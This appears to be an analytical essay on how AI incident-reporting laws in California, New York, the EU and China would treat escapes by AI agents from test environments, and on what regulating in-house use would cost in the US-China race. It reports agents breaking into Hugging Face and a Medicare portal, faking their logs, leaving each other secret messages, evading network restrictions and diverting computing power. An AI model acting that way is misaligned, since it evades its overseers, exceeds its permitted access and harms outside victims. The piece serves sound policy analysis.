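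A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control much more broadly, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, whether or not anyone gets hurt, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. California must review the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers every year, but it does not have to review the law's definition of an incident.

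New York copied California's fourth category and its exclusion for evaluations, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows. The main difference is that developers have 72 hours to report in New York, against 15 days in California. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* adds that the duty arises once developers reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The reasonable-belief standard helps when the facts are still unclear, as they usually are in the first days after an escape, but not when the facts are clear and fall outside the definition. Both states require a developer to disclose an incident within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

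The European code covers the case better. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP. An intrusion into another company's systems fits the first description. For infrastructure, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy group ALLAI, notes that the two-day period starts when the company becomes aware and that reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement is enough. The signatories' commitments apply throughout development, so a company would struggle to argue that a test doesn't count, though it could still argue that the Act doesn't apply to the model.

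The Commission has tried to make companies less afraid of reporting. It says a report is no admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the law firm doubts this will hold in practice. The Commission also wants companies to record relevant information continuously, because it worries that evidence from before an incident is easily lost or overwritten. This is important for agents, which can produce enormous logs and sometimes tamper with them.

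### China's four hours

China has the shortest deadline, but it comes from a general cybersecurity rule not written for AI. The rule, the CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, took effect on 1 November 2025. Ordinary network operators have four hours to report and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities*. These deadlines apply to the more serious incidents. PwC's *China’s cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) ranks the requirements among the strictest in the world.

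When it published the measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) defined an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and that negatively affects the state, society or the economy. The cause can be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a defect in software or hardware, or force majeure. The list doesn't include AI agents, but an agent's escape through a software flaw would fit at least two of the causes. The CAC's explanation mentions no exception for tests or unreleased products. The duty falls on anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, which includes a laboratory with its own computing cluster.

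So an agent's act in a test can be reportable in China if it does enough damage. A December 2023 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China put an incident in its most serious grade if direct economic losses reached 100 million yuan (about $14 million) or if the personal information of more than 100 million people leaked. The final figures may differ. That loss threshold is about a seventieth of the damage that SB 53 requires. The invented case, with losses of a few million dollars, would fall below the top grade but might reach a lower one that still has to be reported.

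There are two weak points. An escape that does no damage outside the company would not count, however alarming it was. The damage must also affect "the nation, society, and economy" (in the law firm DLA Piper's 2025 translation), most naturally read as China's. If a Hangzhou laboratory's agents broke into a company in California, the laboratory could argue that it had nothing to report.

If the victim were also in China, it would have its own duty to report within four hours, whether or not it knew who the intruder was. China Law Library's translation of the measures, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, makes the national and provincial cyberspace offices responsible for coordinating reports, so the CAC could learn of the intrusion even if the laboratory did not report it. American officials have no equally general source of victim reports under the AI laws.

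| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU, if the Act covers the model | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due before the incident | Safety plan; summaries of in-house risk assessments, every three months by default | The same, plus a disclosure statement | Description of safety processes; full report if in-house use counts as placing on the market | Nothing to the CAC |
| Is the agents' intrusion reportable? | Only if they deceived the developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Same definition | Probably | Yes, if the damage is serious enough and affects China |
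| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 5 days; 2 days for critical infrastructure | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure operators |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | Cyberspace authorities |
| Who can order a stop | No official under SB 53 | No official under the RAISE Act | The Commission can request mitigation | In practice, the CAC, police or Party leaders |
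| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Probably 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), plus informal sanctions |

The Chinese penalty is the maximum under the Cybersecurity Law for the most serious consequences. That law contains the general duty to report, so the same penalty scale probably applies to a company that hides an incident. The formal fines in California, New York and China are all trivial for a large developer.

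Ordering a stop also assumes that the company can carry it out. A 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53, unlike the earlier bill SB 1047, did not require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut a model down. The version under review still included yearly outside audits, which lawmakers later dropped. On 20 September 2026, an automated kill switch failed and an AI model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly digest from the London law firm Fladgate.

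### What happened after the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, including one it hadn't released. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but OpenAI had no comparable duty to tell the public that its models had done the hacking.

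At a California legislative committee hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His office later added that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Outsiders had not yet published their findings when Snow spoke. In late August, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like the deception in SB 53's fourth category than a break-in does. It is unclear whether this would have changed the state's answer, because officials would still have had to find materially increased catastrophic risk.

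OpenAI chose to let those investigators in, and it set the terms. They could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Members of Congress demanded records and got little. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, which could cover the questions that the outside investigators could not examine.

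The breach led OpenAI to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI suggested that the state require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That would cover the period in which the July agents escaped, and by itself it wouldn't delay research, since the models could keep running under observation. But a monitoring requirement alone wouldn't oblige developers to tell the state what they find. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom went further and signed an order to speed up independent oversight and advance a kill switch for rogue models, with expert recommendations due within two months.

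Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He is not a neutral judge, and nobody can test his claim because the bill never took effect. It would have required yearly audits and a kill switch, so an auditor might have looked at OpenAI's test environment before July, though an annual visit could also have missed it.

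Even if SB 53 had applied, the public might have learned less from a report than it did from OpenAI. A developer has to give the state only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved in-house use. The report is exempt from the public records law. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary, but only of anonymised and combined information. In such a case, the law would mainly help by giving officials an early warning while the company was still working out what had happened.

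### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the portal Australia's Medicare system uses to report statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about it on 23 September, at least twelve weeks after the intrusion. Days later OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving American federal agencies. Fladgate lists the Medicare case among a series of escapes from test environments.

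This incident would have been even harder to classify as a critical safety incident under SB 53 than the Hugging Face breach, since nobody appears to have been injured and the portal handled statistics. The European deadlines would have applied only if the Act covered the model. New York's law was not yet in force, and its 72-hour deadline would not have applied to an incident outside the law's definition.

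Shorter deadlines would not help a foreign government whose computers the agents have entered, because SB 53 has no provision for notifying it. A developer in San Francisco reports to California authorities, who may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. The Chinese measures likewise send reports to Chinese authorities. Ziosi and her co-authors expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. At present, the Australian government depends on the developer's goodwill, its own security staff or diplomacy to learn of such an incident.

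By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds, Axios reported. Most were presumably minor, but no US or Chinese rule could sensibly require companies to report that many incidents to an official within hours. Whoever writes the next rules will have to decide which incidents matter before they cause damage.

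### Chinese incidents and the missing ones

The best-documented Chinese case is ROME, the Alibaba-linked agent that made an unauthorised outside connection during development and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Its developers appear to have disclosed the incident themselves. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), for both actions and notes that the agent's task had authorised neither. *Let It Flow* presents ROME together with the systems used to train it, one of which runs agents in "secure, sandboxed environments".

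ROME would probably not have been reportable anywhere. The known damage was to its owner's computing budget, which falls well short of harm to Chinese society or the economy, and of any threshold in California. A research paper is also a poor substitute for an incident report, because developers choose when to publish and how much to tell. Still, ROME's developers volunteered something embarrassing, as DeepSeek did in September 2026 when it described agents trying to get around safeguards in its training system. Chinese companies evidently can disclose such incidents without being legally required to.

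Chinese developers have disclosed far fewer incidents than American companies have. Of several possible explanations, the most obvious is that they have kept incidents quiet. In July KQED listed companies that had revealed no containment failures, among them Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers, and warned that this didn't mean there had been none. By the end of September Google and Meta had both confirmed failures. Some of those may have happened after July, but in July an outsider could not have told the two companies' silence from that of Alibaba or Moonshot. American companies also face state attorneys general, congressional letters, reporters with sources on the staff, and employees who resign in public. When a Chinese company reports an incident to the CAC, the regulator may never make it public.

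Chinese agents may also be less capable. The July escape involved a pre-release model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the strongest on the market, and the agents found a previously unknown software flaw. A weaker model in the same test might have tried to escape and failed. ROME fits this explanation, since ordinary security systems stopped it.

Or Chinese laboratories may have had fewer chances to fail. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters to measure how well its models could hack. No major Chinese developer has published comparable test results for a frontier text model. If these companies run fewer such tests, on fewer chips, they will have fewer escapes without being more careful.

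A company with sparse logs could also fail to report an incident because it never noticed it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* discusses a monitoring method that compares an agent's recorded actions with a list of permitted ones. This method might have flagged ROME's outside connection, but only if the agent had used a tool that logged the destination.

The evidence can't fully separate these explanations, but reports from foreign victims provide a partial check. A Chinese company can keep a failed escape or a strange training run to itself, while it has much less control over what an American or European company says after an intrusion. Hugging Face, for example, found its intruder without any help from OpenAI. Reuters found no sign of a Chinese agent that had escaped to the wider internet on its own. That makes it somewhat more likely that large escapes into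 foreign systems really have been rarer among Chinese developers, although a victim may not be able to tell whose agents it has caught. The lack of reports about smaller failures inside Chinese laboratories is much weaker evidence that those are rarer, since in most cases nobody outside would know.

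## How much the difference matters in the race

Chinese developers must regularly report less to their government about unreleased models than Californian developers must report to theirs, although Beijing has more power to intervene. According to the race objection, the United States would lose its lead if it regulated in-house use while that difference lasts. For this reason, Trump cancelled the first version of his executive order on testing in May 2026, hours before the signing ceremony, telling reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Sheehan 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). He signed a milder version two weeks later.

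### China's record under strict rules

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, answers that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. The 2023 rules on generative AI slowed companies at first. Some waited months for permission to launch, and others switched from generative AI to industrial applications. China's best models were then far behind, and the gap looked likely to widen. But by early 2025 DeepSeek's models were good enough to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology shares.

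He doesn't claim that regulation caused this, and gives more weight to capital, research talent and computing power. He thinks the same factors explain why American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year. But he credits the way China regulates. Officials issued narrow rules quickly, left the details to technical standards that companies helped to write, and learned from years of meetings with developers, which made enforcement more reasonable.

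China's record is a good reply to the claim that regulation as such loses the race, but a much weaker reply to the objection about in-house use. The tests Sheehan describes come before a public release, and a company can use its own model while it waits, so we can't tell from China's record how much a wait before in-house use would slow a developer down. Oversight also wasn't uniformly strict over the four years, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that officials relaxed it after ChatGPT. Nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have caught up without the rules.

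Chinese companies have to vet their training data long before a launch, and they have made rapid progress while doing so. This suggests that laboratories elsewhere can also absorb a fair amount of record-keeping during development.

### How far ahead the American models are

Published estimates of the American lead in 2026 run from about three months to about eight. CAISI, the federal testing centre, gave the longest estimate after it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Epoch AI found that the gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models has averaged four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills and gives four to seven months. A later result for hacking skills, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is six to seven months. The shortest estimate comes from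 yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a tracker built on a public index of benchmark scores.

| Source | Models compared | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with released American models | Five fields, some tests private | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight with best closed models | General index | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 with the first closed model to reach its score | General index | 3.4 months |
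| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI uses a method from exam marking, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI then finds the American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one and counts the months between their releases. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the test, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about twelve times as high.

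The choice of tests accounts for a lot of the disagreement. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI added private tests, which a developer can't train for. On one of these, which involves rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private testers sometimes reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and so exaggerate the gap. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's model itself and reproducing one of the company's own results.

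Epoch AI's comparison is also between open-weight and closed models rather than between countries. Many of the strongest open-weight models in its data are Chinese, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, so the four-month gap is some evidence of China's position. But a Chinese company's closed model would be counted in the other group.

Turning scores into months adds another problem. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to eight points on its index. Epoch notes that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. When American companies release several much better models in quick succession, a Chinese model can match one that is only a few months old and still be far behind the best. In June, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the yaroslavvb tracker's index, level with a model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60.

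It is hard to tell whether the lead is growing. AISI puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, it did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but was still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

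All these figures are based on released models, but a rule on in-house use would affect unreleased ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an average lag of about seven months and adds two for unreleased American models, on the grounds that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their best models for months while Chinese laboratories seem to rush theirs out. The two months are the author's personal estimate. A larger in-house lead is plausible, but its real size is unknown, and a Chinese laboratory's much better unreleased model would not show up in any of these measures.

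### What a slowdown would cost

Although the size of the American lead is uncertain, we can calculate how long a lead of a given size would last under a slowdown. Suppose American and Chinese companies both make one month's worth of progress every month, with the Chinese companies L months behind. If a rule then slows the American companies by a fraction s, they lose s months of their lead each month, so the lead is gone after L/s months. With a lead of four months and a slowdown of 10%, that takes 4/0.1, or 40 months. The table gives the time in months for other cases, including the nine-month lead that ChinaTalk's estimate implies for unreleased models.

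| Lead | 1% slower | 10% slower | 25% slower | 50% slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 400 | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 months | 700 | 70 | 28 | 14 |
| 9 months | 900 | 90 | 36 | 18 |

A lead can become uncomfortably small well before it disappears. A 10% slowdown would cut the four-month lead to 1.6 months after two years. David Sacks's phrase "every month counts" is a fair description of a rule that slows work by 25%, but a poor one of a rule that slows it by 1%.

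A reporting duty probably belongs near the left of the table. Even if it took 1% of a laboratory's research effort, which would mean many people writing summaries, the shortest lead in the table would last more than 33 years. The Illinois audit might take somewhat more effort during the weeks when the auditor is on site.

The effect of a compulsory test before in-house use is harder to estimate, because the company can keep using its old model while it waits and loses only the extra speed the new one would have given it. If the new model would make research 20% faster and the test takes two weeks, the company loses about a fifth of half a month, or three days. With three new models a year, that comes to about 0.3 months of progress, a slowdown of 2.5%, and a four-month lead would last 160 months. If the test took two months, the slowdown would be 10% and the lead would last 40 months. The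 improvement from one model to the next matters as much as the length of the test. A company that expected its next model to double the speed of research would lose five times as much from the same wait.

A full pause shortens a lead once, by the length of the pause. A single two-week pause would cut a four-month lead by about half a month. Pausing for two weeks every quarter would slow progress by about 17% and use up the same lead in two years.

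### What the 2026 pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026, after the escapes from test environments. In August OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. Axios reported at the time that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

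By simple arithmetic, OpenAI's two-week pause set it back by at most half a month. The actual delay was probably shorter, since other research continued and the company could use the idle chips elsewhere. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, six days after it lifted the hold on the large run. Anthropic paused only part of its training, so an estimate of several weeks lost would be too high.

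OpenAI's next stoppage came much closer to a ban on in-house use. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. An agent that writes code and runs experiments works through tools, so this would have taken the best models away from much of the company's research. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A two-month pause that stopped progress completely would use up half of a four-month lead, though researchers could still fall back on older models.

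The companies stopped because they had lost control of their own agents, though no law required them to, so poor containment can also slow a company in the race. A monitoring rule that slowed a laboratory by 1% would set it back about four days a year. If the rule prevented a single two-week pause every four years, it would save roughly as much time as it took. It might not prevent one, and a company that learned from its own accidents would need the rule less.

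The published leads are a poor guide to how much these pauses delayed companies. Epoch AI's October figure on hacking came out after the August pauses, but it compares models that companies had already released. Delays to unreleased work might appear in such figures months later, when the next models come out, or be hard to distinguish from other causes of late releases.

### Scarce computing power

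The table assumes that Chinese companies keep up their pace whatever happens in America. Most of them are limited by chips. According to an estimate by the think tank IFP that ChinaTalk uses, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on the past relationship between computing power and capability, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

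If that relationship holds, limits on computing power would set American companies back surprisingly little. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power corresponds to a little over three months. A rule that made the companies use 10% of their chips for safety tests would take away only about 0.15 of a doubling, or half a month in total, and the loss wouldn't grow every month as the losses in the table do. Giving up half of their chips would lose them a little over three months. The ChinaTalk essay therefore concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the American lead without necessarily ending it. The calculation depends heavily on past trends, though, and it covers limits on chips rather than a ban on using new models for research.

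Export controls are the main reason for the gap in chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that American-led controls on chips and the machines that make them were limiting Chinese developers, who had to choose between improving their next model and preparing for further sanctions. RAND still expected China to remain at least a close second. Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026, limiting remote access to advanced chips in the week the leaders met in Shenzhen, according to Amar Ujala's *APEC समिट*. Experts thought the new limits might close a loophole worth billions of dollars. The limits could raise the ratio above 16, since IFP's figure includes chips rented abroad.

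Other Chinese strengths don't seem to make up for the shortage. Qian points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn the power into computing. Cheap electricity does little more than help a company run less efficient chips. She also cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still there in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

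The chip shortage also limits how much a Chinese laboratory can gain from being unregulated. Running thousands of research agents takes chips that the company would otherwise use to train models or serve paying customers. So an unregulated Chinese laboratory could still get less from in-house use than a regulated American one.

### Copying from American models

Chinese companies have also relied on American releases, so their speed depends partly on that of their rivals. IFP estimates that distillation has recovered about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that computing power should have given American companies. A ChinaTalk article uses the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. Besides distilling, a follower can buy training data and practice environments months later for a fraction of the price, imitate methods that have already worked, or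 steal secrets. The article estimates that without any of this, Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind.

These estimates rest on thin evidence, mainly experiments that DeepSeek published about its R1 model, and ChinaTalk notes that other estimates vary a good deal. The objection that Chinese engineers use their chips more cleverly is only partly convincing. They have made real advances in efficiency, but American labs can copy those advances and have more computing power to test their own ideas.

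An American lead lasts longer during a slowdown if Chinese companies' progress depends on that of American companies. Suppose that when American companies slow by a fraction s, Chinese companies slow by some share d of that. A lead of L months then lasts L/(s(1 − d)) months. With a four-month lead and a 10% slowdown, it lasts 80 months if d is one half, compared with 40 if d is zero. If d were 1, the lead would never close, because the followers would slow as much as the leader. Nobody has measured d. IFP's figures describe how much ground the followers have recovered, not how quickly they would move if the leader slowed.

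The effect on the race also depends on whether a rule covers release or in-house use. Outsiders can't distil a model that only the developer's staff can reach. If a rule made companies test for six more months before release, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, while American researchers kept using those models in-house. ChinaTalk expects such a delay to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. A rule on in-house use gives the Americans no such advantage, because it slows their research directly and hurts Chinese laboratories only later, when the next American release arrives late.

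American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. The defences also can't hide the commands a model issues or the code it writes, because programming customers have to see them, and Chinese laboratories can train on both. Programming seems to be the skill these laboratories have copied most, and it is also the one that in-house research needs most.

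If the defences worked, the Chinese lag might grow to 13 months, but Chinese companies would no longer slow down when American ones did. These two effects nearly cancel out. Under a 10% slowdown, a 13-month lead with no dependence lasts 130 months, and a seven-month lead with d at one half lasts 140. Both are far longer than the weeks people argue about in the policy debate.

### When AI does the research

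The most serious version of the race objection concerns the point when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. If Chinese companies pass through the same stages as American ones L months later, slowing the American companies by 10% (s = 0.1) closes the gap after L/s months, whether progress is steady or accelerating.

Faster progress makes each month of lead worth more. If some capability doubles every four months, a two-week lead means a model about 9% better. If it doubles every month, the same two weeks mean about 41%. A government that believed progress that fast was close would be much more reluctant to give up two weeks.

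An in-house rule can also reduce how much AI speeds up research. Suppose unreleased models make research twice as fast, and an American law bans their use. American companies would work at half the speed they otherwise could. If Chinese companies got the same benefit from their own models and faced no ban, a four-month American lead would last eight months. If the models made research four times as fast, the lead would last a little over five months. A ban would barely slow companies while AI was a minor help, but it would slow them drastically once AI did most of the work, which is also when Stix and colleagues would most want somebody to check that work.

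Assuming that Chinese companies would get the same benefit is generous to them, because their models are weaker and they have fewer chips to run them on. But a ban would give them the lead even if their benefit were considerably smaller, because an American company without AI systems to do research would progress at its old speed.

Reporting duties and audits take about the same share of a developer's effort however fast it works. A two-week test sets a developer back more as models improve, for the reason given earlier, but legislators could shorten the test or let researchers use the new model under supervision while it runs. The objection is therefore strong against a ban or a long wait during rapid automation, but weak against the rules that California, New York and Illinois have passed.

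A slowdown could also cost American companies sales, but ChinaTalk doubts that the revenue would all go to Chinese rivals. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### The talks with Beijing

A rule that delays developers by a few days a year hardly needs a Chinese counterpart. A long compulsory wait might, and then each government would want to know whether the other was enforcing its side. Trump and Xi agreed to much less at the White House in September 2026. The terms the White House published, as reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), were a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. Trump had said beforehand that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". Beijing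 had shown no more interest than Washington in slowing down. According to the Trivium China Podcast, the state newspaper China Daily had dismissed Amodei's call to pace the frontier as a "self-serving bid for profit".

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country as one possible trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

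Neither country has quite the system Triolo describes. The American duties are in state laws. China's four-hour rule may not cover an agent that breaks into an American company, in which case the Chinese authorities could have nothing to pass on.

Describing the plans on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models "before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In-house use begins before release. A week after Bessent spoke, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

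Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest result was their agreement, as Bessent described it afterwards, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and Bessent's more specific account doesn't confirm that anything binds developers. At the same summit, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he would firmly oppose any global attempt to regulate or limit AI.

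The United States will go on restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, Bessent said, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, with the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. Chip controls protect the American lead, which leaves room for domestic rules, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that a proposal for joint restraint is another way of holding China back.

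Checking the other side's in-house use would be far harder than exchanging alerts. A foreign government can estimate how many chips a company owns, but it can't tell from outside whether they are serving customers or running agents that design the next model. Inspectors would need access to logs, staff and perhaps the models themselves. Both sides already worry about stolen secrets, so each would probably see the other's inspectors as spies.

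Each government could instead rely on its own inspectors and share their conclusions, but that requires both trust and a domestic inspection system. At present, only Illinois has put such a system into law. The Trivium podcast suggests, based on China's conduct over COVID-19, that its government would withhold information after a major AI accident. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

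If an escape had victims in either country, that country's government could still learn of it from them and complain to the other through the channel. In-house use that caused no such accident would remain hidden from the other country.
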